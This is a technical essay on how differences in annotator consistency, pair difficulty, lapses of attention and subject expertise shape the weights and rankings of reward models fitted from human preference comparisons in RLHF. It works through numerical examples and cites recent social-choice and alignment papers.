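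Each voter in an ordinary election casts a full vote, but here noise reduces the weight of each annotator's vote. On a pair with a gap of 1, the careful annotator casts a net 0.91 votes for the preferred answer (95% minus 5%), and the hurried one only 0.24. Some developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. It doesn't restore the lost weight, because the majority is counted from the same noisy labels, and B would still need eight hurried supporters.

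*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system based on the pooled fit gives every person the same expected utility as one that answers each question by picking an annotator at random and copying one of that person's noisy choices. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, that training and use involve the same mix of questions, and that the system chooses between answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts. An annotator's errors then pass directly into the system's behaviour. When the random draw picks a hurried annotator, the system gives the answer that this person likes less 38% of the time. If nobody made errors, each person's influence would depend only on their share of the labels.

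This gives annotators a reason to appear more certain than they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule. In our example, a hurried annotator who always chose B would increase their contribution to the pooled fit from 0.1225 to 0.5, about fourfold. In separate fits, the fitted gap would grow without limit unless the developer penalized large rewards.

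The same confounding affects attempts to replace the pooled fit. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's own choices in four datasets, including one with 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers. They then used the fitted preferences to calculate which system would maximize total welfare. With equal welfare weights, total welfare is the sum of the separately fitted utilities, so people who choose more consistently count for more. They also report that participants in studies of kidney allocation and food donation differed mostly in the strength of their preferences, not the direction, but differences in consistency would produce the same pattern.

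Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue for averaging the rewards of different types of user. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the labels. But they assume everyone has the same choice curve, so the labels fix each type's rewards except for an added constant. If the coefficients are unknown, the rewards still fit the labels after one type's rewards are multiplied by a positive number. The only weighted averages whose ranking never changes under this rescaling are those that give all the weight to a single type, which amounts to a dictatorship.

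### Average utility and strong preferences

Even if every annotator had the same β, a pooled fit would not generally rank answers by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them but very valuable to the low-income minority.

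Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 units, so the chatbot should mention them. But if people always choose the answer they prefer, 80% of labels go against mentioning the grants, and the fitted gap is ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. With β = 1 for everyone, the majority chooses less consistently, and 41.5% of labels favor mentioning the grants, which is still less than half. If the majority's β fell to 0.2 while the minority's stayed at 1, the share would rise to 56%, and the fitted utility would be higher for mentioning them. Unequal noise can therefore improve the result by accident when the people who care less also choose less consistently.

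Siththaranjan and colleagues find that, under mild conditions, the pooled fit ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This assumption fairly describes random slips by people with similar tastes, but it fails for the grants, where opinions about one answer are lopsided. They also caution that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they don't treat average utility as the right target in every case.

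No algorithm can recover the average utility gap from anonymous labels. Suppose two annotators, both with β = 1, judge the same pair, and 73% of their combined labels favour A. They could both have a gap of 1, for an average of 1, or one could have a gap of 10 and the other a gap of −0.15, for an average of 4.9. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with just two annotators and unlimited data, the error of any algorithm that doesn't know who gave which label can be arbitrarily large. If β were the same for everyone, knowing who gave each label would solve this problem, because the developer could fit each person separately. If β varies, the separate fits still have different scales.

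### When no single reward fits

Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of different people's logit choices is usually not itself a logit model, so the pooled fit is usually only an approximation. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. This measure weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

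*Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example of how this can reverse a direct comparison. People choose A over B about 52.5% of the time, A over C about 52.5% of the time, and B over C about 62.2% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because its large margin over C raises its average win rate above A's.

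The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer chose to show. If the A–B pair appears w times as often as each of the other two, the same approximation gives

r(A) − r(B) ≈ 0.1 × (w − 2)/(w + ½).

B is ahead when all pairs are equally common. A overtakes B once people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with C, even if nobody's preferences or noise change.

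Some sets of choices are inconsistent with every reward function. Dong and colleagues consider three answers in a cycle, where the first beats the second two-thirds of the time, the second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first by the same margin. Each result implies a reward gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the gaps around the cycle add up to 2.08, but for any reward function they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, even though each pair has a clear majority. Richer features don't help, because they let the reward model distinguish more answers, which can expose more cycles.

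Real reward models also have to compute every reward from the same limited set of features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under this restriction, a fitted model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The results about Borda counts and effective weights are therefore best understood as applying to sufficiently flexible reward models. With fewer features, an annotator's influence on one pair also depends on how that pair resembles all the others.

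### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost by relying on comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility they could have had. The analysis assumes that all users have utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β.

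If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the utility gap, win rates would add up to average utilities and the Borda winner would be the best answer. The logistic curve flattens out, so a strong preference earns fewer extra votes per unit of utility than a weak one. Gölz and colleagues compare the curve's slope at zero with its average slope up to the largest possible gap. The ratio between the two is

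R = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the pooled fit has a distortion of at most R². When there are many answers and each user makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below R.

| Common β | No method can guarantee less than | Pooled fit is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

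The proof of the lower limit resembles the Pell Grant example. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The majority gets a tiny utility from every other answer and nothing from the special one. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every answer wins half its comparisons, so nobody can tell from the labels that the special answer has R times the average utility of the others.

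The apparent benefit of noise in the table depends on every annotator being equally noisy. If everyone is as hurried as our β = 0.5 annotators, the pooled fit loses at most 4% of the achievable average utility. But suppose two careful annotators (β = 3) prefer A and seven hurried ones (β = 0.5) prefer B, and each assigns a utility of 1 to their preferred answer and 0 to the other. The pooled share for A is 50.5%, so A wins with an average utility of 2/9, while B would have provided 7/9. The distortion is 3.5, which exceeds the limits for both a population with β = 3 throughout and one with β = 0.5 throughout.

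The loss is greater when the gaps are smaller. If the preferred answer is worth only 0.1, A wins against as many as 11 hurried annotators, and the distortion is 5.5. The distortion can approach 6, the ratio of the two coefficients. If the hurried annotators chose almost at random, their β would be close to zero and the distortion would have no upper limit.

The theorem still holds when the coefficients are unequal, but its guarantee then covers the average of utilities after each person's utilities are multiplied by their consistency, β. A hurried annotator with β = 0.5 and utilities of 0 and 1 makes the same choices as someone with β = 3 and utilities of 0 and 1/6. With utilities rescaled to β = 3, the two careful annotators gain a total of 2 from A, while the seven hurried ones gain only 1.17 from B, so A is the better answer by this measure.

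A different voting rule doesn't remove this problem. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that developers can reproduce other classical voting rules by changing the formula that a fit minimizes. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that the Copeland rule performs well when voters choose with logit noise. Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot so that its answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any alternative chatbot. In their model it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. These methods are improvements when β is the same for everyone and there are many answers. But with only A and B to choose from, each method picks the answer with more than half of the pooled labels, which is still A in the example with seven hurried annotators.

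The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the distortion worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion of standard RLHF grows exponentially with β, because the answers people compared are very different from those the chatbot tends to produce. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyze this mismatch more finely for RLHF with limits on the size of the reward, and call RLHF a decent way to maximize average utility. The worst cases for a shared β may therefore matter less in practice than unequal coefficients, which cause a large loss even in the simplest example with two answers.

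### Rescaling everyone and rescaling one person

Multiplying the whole fitted reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength τ by 10, so it changes only how far training moves the chatbot from its starting point. The same answers gain the most probability either way.

The average of the separate fits for two careful and ten hurried annotators favours A by 0.083. A chatbot that starts out giving A and B equally often and is trained on this reward at τ = 1 will end up giving A 1.09 times as often as B. Multiplying the reward by 10 raises the ratio to 2.3. As Halpern and colleagues note, strong optimization can turn a small error in the reward into a large shift in behaviour. But no positive multiplier will make the chatbot favour B.

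If one careful annotator is tired for a week, their β might fall from 3 to 1.5 while their utilities and the overall scale stay the same. The careful side then contributes 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the hurried side still contributes 5, so the average favours B by 0.042. With the reward multiplied by 10, the chatbot gives B 1.5 times as often as A. No choice of τ will make the average favour A again, because τ multiplies everyone's contribution by the same factor.

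Changing everyone's noise by the same factor doesn't change the winner when annotators are fitted separately, because it rescales every contribution equally. It can change the winner in a pooled fit, because choice probabilities aren't proportional to utility gaps. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user, one that assigns three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and another that assigns them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility, at 5 compared with 4.5 for the first. With β = 1 for everyone, the first answer wins 53.6% of its comparisons with the other two and the second wins 51.1%, so the pooled fit ranks the first higher. With β = 0.5 for everyone, the figures are 52.0% and 53.4%, so the second ranks higher. Adjusting τ after the fit can't undo a ranking that the annotators' noise helped determine.

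## What pair difficulty does to the weights

Annotators' effective weights depend on the pairs they judge as well as on their coefficients. People choose less consistently on difficult pairs, and a pair can be difficult for two reasons. It may be close, meaning the two answers are almost equally good and the utility gap is small. Or it may be complex, meaning the answers are hard to compare even though one is clearly better overall. An example of a complex pair is an accurate but rude explanation of a tax rule and a friendly one with a mistake.

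The Boltzmann-rational model accounts for pairs that are hard to judge because the options have similar utilities, since a small utility gap gives a choice probability near 50%. It doesn't account for pairs that are hard to judge because the options are complex, since it assigns each annotator a single β for all pairs.

### Close pairs reward consistency

An annotator's contribution to a pooled fit, σ(β_i g_i) − ½, can't exceed ½, which counts as a full vote. The careful annotator's contribution (β = 3) gets close to that limit at a fairly small gap, while the hurried annotator's (β = 0.5) gets close only at a larger one.

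| Utility gap | Careful annotator contributes | Hurried annotator contributes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0744 | 0.0125 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.0622 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.453 | 0.122 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.231 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.493 | 1.01 |

If two careful annotators prefer A by 0.1, it takes 12 hurried annotators with the opposite preference to outvote them. At a gap of 4, it takes three. Consistent annotators therefore have much more weight on close pairs, but all annotators approach equal weight as pairs get easier.

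The utility gap in the table is specific to each annotator, so a pair can divide the group without being close for any of them. If half the annotators strongly prefer the first goldfish poem and half strongly prefer the second, the labels split evenly even though everyone finds the choice easy. The labels would also split evenly if nobody could tell the poems apart.

Developers influence the weights by choosing which pairs to collect. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward, because large gaps are hard to estimate. This is good advice if all annotators are equally consistent. In a mixed group, following it also moves the pooled fit towards the top of the table, where one careful annotator has as much weight as six hurried ones.

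### When annotators get different pairs

Suppose two annotators both have β = 1, but one receives pairs with a gap of 0.3 and the other receives pairs with a gap of 2. The first picks the better answer 57% of the time, and the second picks it 88% of the time. A score based on agreement with the better answer, or with the majority, would rank the second annotator far above the first, although they are equally consistent. If a company sends the pairs with the smallest gaps to its most trusted annotators, those annotators could get the worst scores.

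*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests multiplying each annotator's part of the training objective by a reliability score. The score depends partly on how often the annotator gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The first annotator would do so 51% of the time and the second 79%. If the score were this rate alone, each of the second annotator's labels would count about 1.5 times as much as each of the first's.

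Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, say that their method doesn't unfairly penalize people who label many ambiguous pairs, because it estimates the true preferences and the annotators' reliability together. But the method describes each annotator with a single table, which gives the probability of each label for each possible true preference. The table includes a category for ties, which may catch some close pairs, but the method otherwise has no term for the size of the gap between the two answers. When the method can't determine which answer is better, it divides the annotator's label between the possibilities and credits them with only about half a correct answer, so someone who sees many such pairs will still look less reliable.

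The same method then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. With equal reliability scores and the scaling constant set to 1, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. This is sensible if annotators disagree because the two options are close in utility, but it also gives less weight to pairs on which people have strong and opposite tastes.

A shared-reward fit can correct for unequal assignment because it compares each annotator's record with the gaps of the pairs they actually saw. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, derive an algorithm that alternates between updating the rewards and updating the coefficients. For each label, let d be the current reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so d is negative when the annotator goes against the fitted ranking. The annotator's new coefficient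 is

β = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where κ is at most ¼ and gets smaller as β|d| increases.

With 100 labels and the correct rewards, the first annotator's numerator is (57.4 − 42.6) × 0.3 ≈ 4.5. Since κ is 0.248, the denominator is 2 × 100 × 0.248 × 0.3² ≈ 4.5. For the second annotator, the numerator and denominator are both about 152. Both annotators therefore get the correct value, β = 1.

This correction works only if the fitted gaps match the annotators' own gaps, which requires the annotators to share utilities. Their pairs must also overlap, either in the answers judged or in the features of those answers. If only the first annotator judges the close pairs and nothing connects them to the rest, the labels fit β = 1 with a gap of 0.3 and β = 0.15 with a gap of 2 equally well. The convergence analysis by Shejole and colleagues assumes that annotators and answers are matched independently at random,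 which rules out sending the hard pairs to particular annotators.

Even if the developer knew every gap, they would learn little about an annotator's consistency from close pairs. The first annotator's 100 labels give a β of 1 with a standard error of 0.67, while the second's give a standard error of 0.15. The first annotator would need about 1,900 labels to match that precision. The best pairs for measuring consistency have gaps wide enough to make mistakes informative, but not so wide that the annotator never makes any.

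### Annotators who never make a mistake

At a gap of 2, the careful annotator makes a mistake about once in 400 judgments, so ten labels will almost always be unanimous. When they are, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Developers avoid infinite estimates by penalizing large rewards or adding a small amount of imaginary data.

One simple method adds half a label to each side. Ten choices out of ten then count as 10.5 against 0.5, and the fitted gap is ln 21 ≈ 3.0. Twenty out of twenty gives ln 41 ≈ 3.7. Another method subtracts (α/2)g² from the log-likelihood, where α sets the strength of the penalty. For n identical labels, the best estimate satisfies

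n[1 − σ(g)] = αg.

The result depends only on n/α, so ten times as many labels have the same effect as a penalty one-tenth as strong.

| Labels, all for the same answer | Half a label added to each side | Penalty with α = 1 | Penalty with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.2 |

With unlimited data, extra labels don't increase an annotator's weight in separate fits unless the annotator never makes a mistake. If two such annotators have the same preferences but one labelled more pairs, their fitted scales differ, and the developer's choice of penalty determines how large both scales are.

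The penalty can also hide real differences in consistency. At a gap of 6, the product of β and the gap is 18 for the careful annotator and 3 for the hurried one. But the hurried annotator has a 62% chance of getting all ten labels right, and both then receive a fitted gap of 3.0. The sum of separate fits then weights them equally, although it would weight them 6 to 1 with unlimited labels. A developer who wants equal influence may welcome this, but it comes from a shortage of mistakes and would disappear with enough data.

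Developers who estimate the coefficients themselves face the same problem and often use a prior, which pulls each estimate towards a default value. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding emotions, places a prior on each annotator's reliability because each person supplies few labels. It estimates reliability separately for each emotional dimension and cautions that the result is a model estimate for that task, not an independent measure of accuracy. Shejole and colleagues place a prior on the coefficients and a mild penalty on the rewards, partly to stop the scale from drifting. With either prior, the estimate for an annotator with few labels stays near the default, however careful the annotator is.

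### Complex pairs

More labels don't solve the problem of complexity. To represent it, the model needs a number c(a, b) that is larger when two answers are harder to compare:

P(a over b) = σ(β_i[u_i(a) − u_i(b)] / c(a, b)).

The coefficient for a particular pair is then β_i/c(a, b). Si distinguishes two general versions of this model. In the moderate utility model, c behaves like a distance, so if a and b are easy to compare and b and d are too, then a and d can't be extremely hard to compare. The weak utility model drops this restriction.

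A complex pair with a gap of 4 and c = 4 produces the same choices as a simple pair with a gap of 1, so a fit that ignores complexity will estimate the gap at a quarter of its true size. Complexity also lowers every annotator's weight in a pooled fit, and it lowers the hurried annotator's the most. At a gap of 4, the careful annotator outweighs the hurried one by 1.3 to 1 on a simple pair and by 3.7 to 1 on this complex pair.

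Once β depends on the pair, we can no longer recover even the ratios between a single annotator's utility gaps from their labels. Si notes that the loss from mistakes can then be much larger than the standard model implies, because people who choose almost at random may still have a lot at stake.

### Evidence that complexity adds noise

The best evidence comes from experiments in which the same person faces the same choice twice. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that comparisons are hard when people have to trade one feature against another. They asked participants to choose the cheaper phone plan for a customer whose budget and data use the participants knew. For example, a plan that costs $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one that costs $10.95 a month and $4.45 per gigabyte. The monthly fees are nearly the same, so the plan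 with cheaper data costs less for almost any customer. Replacing the first plan with one that costs $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte makes the comparison much harder.

The researchers measured complexity by dividing the difference in value between two options by the total distance between them on their separate features. A low ratio means a harder choice, because large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out. When one option was better on almost everything, participants changed their answer about 5% of the time when asked again. On the hardest trade-offs, they changed it more than four times as often.

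In the Boltzmann-rational model, if annotators reverse their choice 5% of the time when they label the same pair again, the implied log-odds are about 3.6. A 20% reversal rate implies about 2.1. If the true utility gap were the same in both cases, a fit with a constant β would understate it by more than 40% on the harder questions.

The relationship stayed the same when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the exact difference in value, which they could do because each plan's cost was known. They needed this control because the ratio includes that difference, so some of the increase could have come from closeness. Differences between people can't explain the increase either, because participants received random sets of questions and the researchers compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones. Choices between delayed payments showed a similar fourfold increase, and for lotteries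 the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%. The phone plans provide the cleanest test because in the other two experiments the researchers had to estimate the values from people's choices.

Earlier work tried to detect complexity without repeated choices. *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior* (Swait and Adamowicz, working paper 1999, journal version 2001) let the scale of the errors depend on the entropy of each set of options. Entropy measures how evenly the predicted choice probabilities are spread. It is zero when one option is certain to be chosen and highest when all options are equally likely.

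Swait and Adamowicz analysed ten datasets, four of real choices and six of experimental ones, on subjects such as yogurt, couriers, commuting and campsites. They could reject the hypothesis of a constant scale in eight of them. Noise was highest at intermediate entropy in four of those eight, and fell steadily as entropy increased in the other four. They suggested that people might try harder when choices are complex, or that the options might be more similar in utility.

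Entropy can't distinguish these explanations because it is calculated from the utilities. With two options, it depends only on the utility gap, falling from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.37 at a gap of 2. A scale that varies with entropy therefore changes only the shape of the choice curve, and can't represent a difference in complexity between two pairs with the same gap. Swait and Adamowicz also assumed that everyone had the same tastes, and acknowledged that some of the apparent differences in scale might be differences in taste.

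### Complexity or differences between people

If noise depends only on utilities, a person who prefers a to b and b to c should choose a over c at least as consistently as a over b or b over c. Researchers often treat violations of this rule as signs of complexity. Si's 2026 experiment with snacks found a violation. KitKat was chosen over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat was chosen over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. The last comparison could be hard, or some people could want chocolate while others want fruit.

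Si worked out which patterns a mixture of people could produce if each followed the rule, then checked two existing datasets against those patterns. In the first, 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In the second, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original, with 40 responses for each of 4,800 pairs. The table shows how many groups of five options violate each model.

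| Model | Snacks | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Identical people, no differences in complexity | 99.0% | 92.6% |
| Identical people, moderate utility | 57.7% | 24.6% |
| Identical people, weak utility | 26.4% | 7.3% |
| Different people, no differences in complexity | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Differences between people explain the data better than complexity does, and the better fit is not due to greater flexibility. For five options, 4.8% of randomly generated choice patterns fit the model in which people differ, compared with 11.7% for weak utility. The snack experiment also gave direct evidence that tastes differ. Participants compared fruit snacks and M&M's with a chocolate bar, ten times each. Nine participants always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite order.

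These results don't rule out complexity, because a mixture of different people who also find some pairs complex would fit at least as well. Some patterns do require complexity. If 90% of people prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c, at least 80% must hold both preferences and so prefer a to c. Si shows that 60% would be impossible even for a mixture of people who choose with some randomness, unless some comparisons were harder than others. The snack data contain no clear case of this kind, but snacks are familiar and people can judge them at a glance.

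The two studies are compatible. Shubatt and Yang show that trade-offs make individuals less consistent, and Si shows that this effect may be undetectable in choices pooled across people. Preference datasets usually pool choices this way and contain few repeated judgments. A developer who estimates c(a, b) from such labels could mistake a disagreement about values for a hard question, and then discount everyone's labels.

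Allowing for extra noise can also hide differences in preferences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated one group with real preferences and another that chose at random. An analyst who lets the two groups differ in scale can wrongly conclude that they have the same preferences, because a very small scale makes any preferences look like random choice. Likewise, if annotators choose almost at random on complex pairs, a model with a separate scale for those pairs can fit their choices with almost any utilities.

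### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues propose making pairs easier by having annotators compare answers to different prompts instead of the usual two answers to the same prompt. Some prompts tend to get better answers than others, so the utility gaps are larger on average and the labels more accurate. Wider gaps raise accuracy in the same way as a higher annotator β.

Suppose the utilities of answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' average utilities also have a standard deviation of 1. Randomly drawing a pair's two answers from different prompts instead of the same prompt raises the hurried annotator's accuracy from 63.1% to 67.5% and the careful one's from 87.8% to 91.1%. The careful annotator's margin above 50% falls from 2.9 times the hurried one's to about 2.3 times.

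Sun and colleagues tested the idea with 40,000 labels in each of two datasets, using answers from six language models. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts selected better answers, especially when the answers to a single prompt were similar in quality. Randomly drawn pairs were about as similar as pairs chosen for their similarity. If human annotators see pairs like these, many of their comparisons will be close, and close comparisons favour consistent people most.

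However, the annotators in these experiments were simulated by another reward model. Their accuracy depended only on the gap, so comparing across prompts could make a pair easier but never more complex. People may find it much harder to compare a good answer about the South African president with a mediocre poem about a goldfish than to compare two responses to the same prompt. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which comparisons to collect, notes that such judgments make sense only if a single reward function puts answers to different prompts on the same scale. Even if one does, added complexity can cancel the benefit. In the example above, comparing across prompts widens the typical gap by a factor of 1.41, so if it also makes comparisons 1.41 times as complex, accuracy stays the same.

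## Attention, expertise and consistent error

The hurried annotator picks the Ramaphosa answer 62% of the time, and so far a single coefficient, β = 0.5, has represented every cause of the other 38%. The annotator may click without reading, know little about South African politics, or habitually pick the longer answer. Each cause leaves a different pattern in the labels and changes the fitted utilities differently, so no single coefficient can represent them all.

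### Lapses of attention

A low β describes someone who judges every pair imprecisely. An annotator whose mind wanders may instead judge most pairs well and label the rest at random. If a fraction ε of the labels are lapses of this kind, the annotator chooses a over b with probability

P = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε/2,

where Δ now stands for the annotator's own β times their utility gap.

Suppose β = 1 and the lapse rate ε is 0.2. At a utility gap of 1, the annotator picks the better answer 68% of the time instead of 73%, and a fit that ignores lapses recovers a gap of 0.78. At a gap of 5, the annotator's accuracy drops from 99.3% to 89.5%, and the fit recovers a gap of only 2.14. Half of lapses produce the wrong label even on the easiest pairs, so the fitted gap can't exceed ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20.

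| True utility gap | Fitted gap with β = 0.78, no lapses | Fitted gap with β = 1, 20% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.20 |

Lapses shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, whereas a lower β shrinks all of an annotator's gaps by the same proportion. An annotator who cares five times as much about a safety warning as about polite wording will appear to care only 2.8 times as much. A developer who knows the true gaps and fits one coefficient to this annotator's choices will get 0.78 on pairs with a gap of 1 and 0.43 on pairs with a gap of 5.

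Lapses also affect an annotator's effective weight differently from a lower β. In a pooled fit, a lapse rate of ε multiplies the annotator's contribution by 1 − ε whatever the utility gap. A 20% lapse rate therefore reduces their influence by a fifth on every pair, whereas a lower β barely reduces it on easy pairs.

When each annotator is fitted separately, lapses shrink the fitted utility gaps most on easy pairs. Suppose the careful annotator (β = 3) lapses on a fifth of the labels and the hurried one (β = 0.5) never does. At a true gap of 1, their fitted gaps are 1.83 and 0.5, so the careful annotator still counts 3.7 times as much. At a true gap of 5, their fitted gaps are 2.2 and 2.5, so the hurried annotator counts for more.

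Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model a similar process, in which the annotator forms a judgment and a distraction or some other outside factor then reverses the label with probability f. A lapse rate of ε is equivalent to a flip rate of ε/2, because half of all random labels happen to match the judgment. During training, each label pushes the reward towards the answer it favours. If the current fit gives a label probability p, the push is 1 − p in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. In a fit that allows for flips, it is

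(1 − p) × (1 − 2f)p / [(1 − 2f)p + f].

If the ordinary fit gave a label a 1% chance, adding a flip rate of f = 0.1 cuts the label's gradient with respect to the utility difference from 0.99 to 0.07, because a flip is by far the most likely explanation. Giving the annotator β = 0.5 instead would cut it only to 0.45. Ignoring surprising labels makes sense if they are misclicks, but it also discounts an annotator who strongly disagrees with everyone else.

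### Effort and fatigue

Researchers can measure β directly only when they know the gaps. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so each gap was the same for everyone, but the individual coefficients still ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. That is a factor of six, which happens to match the difference between our careful and hurried annotators. According to the paper, these coefficients combine attention, effort and eyesight.

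The experiment also recorded where people looked. For a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step in the real difference between the bars. This effect adds to the log-odds instead of multiplying the gap, so no value of β can represent it. People may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

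Attention can also change during a session. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more became more frequent from the fifth batch, mostly for two of the three annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in the same batches. Three people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the pattern suggests that tired annotators stop judging some of the texts.

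An annotator who isn't paying attention might keep clicking on the left answer in each pair. If the software shuffles the positions, those clicks carry no information about the answers and act as lapses. But if one chatbot's answers always appear on the left, the same clicks look like a strong preference for that chatbot.

A person whose β drops partway through a session will also look like someone who lapses. Suppose an annotator labels the first half of the pairs with β = 3 and, once tired, the second half with β = 0.5. At a gap of 1, they pick the better answer 79% of the time, which corresponds to a constant β of 1.31. At a gap of 4, they pick it 94% of the time, which corresponds to a constant β of only 0.69.

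*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in an annotator's state could distort labels systematically and that the distortion could persist through training. If all the annotators reach the medical questions at the end of a shift, the fit will underestimate how much they care about medical answers, and hiring more annotators on the same schedule won't correct this.

### Paying for attention

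Companies can check annotators' attention with golden questions, whose right answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) represents an annotator's commitment as a number θ between 0 and 1 and models its effect in two ways. In the first, the annotator labels at random with probability 1 − θ, which is the lapse model with ε = 1 − θ. In the second, θ multiplies the reward gap, as β does.

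The researchers recommend questions with very certain answers, which detect lapses well but measure β poorly. At a utility gap of 10, the hurried annotator errs less than 1% of the time, while anyone with a 20% lapse rate errs 10% of the time. An annotator could therefore answer all of these questions correctly and still have a low β on ordinary pairs. Twice the error rate on these questions is an estimate of the lapse rate ε, with a standard error of about 0.085 after 50 questions.

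Liu and colleagues also analyse what happens when annotators earn a bonus for passing. A longer test allows a diligent annotator to ease off until they are just above the pass mark, where the result is uncertain. If effort were fixed, adding questions would quickly make the result almost certain. With effort free to vary, the variance of the result shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. An annotator's commitment thus depends partly on the payment scheme, and a better bonus can raise their fitted utilities without making them care more about the answers.

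The researchers find golden questions automatically by selecting the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets, the model matched human labels on more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. They then compared these questions with explicit instructions, such as "Please select the first option", in a test with 90 paid annotators. Annotators who answered every golden question correctly were more accurate on the other pairs, and the difference was larger than for the explicit instructions, which are easier to spot.

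A reward model's confidence reflects what earlier annotators preferred, so a person with unusual tastes can fail a test based on that confidence while paying full attention. The safest golden questions have answers anyone can look up, such as the name of a president.

### Expertise that varies by subject

Most people judge some subjects better than others. Suppose a nurse has β = 3 on medical questions and 0.5 on tax questions, while an accountant has the reverse. If they prefer opposite answers to a medical question, each with a utility gap of 1, the nurse has 3.7 times the accountant's weight in a pooled fit and 6 times in separate fits. The accountant has the same advantage on a tax question. Giving the nurse more weight is desirable when they disagree about the dose of a drug. But if the nurse is also more consistent in choosing between a blunt and a gentle way of giving a diagnosis,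 the nurse's taste will prevail over the accountant's only because the nurse is more familiar with the subject.

One coefficient per person hides these differences. If the nurse labels both subjects equally often and every gap is 1, the best single coefficient is 1.31, the same as the accountant's. If nine-tenths of the nurse's pairs are medical, the best single coefficient rises to 2.4. A shared-reward fit would then use a coefficient almost five times too high for the nurse's tax labels.

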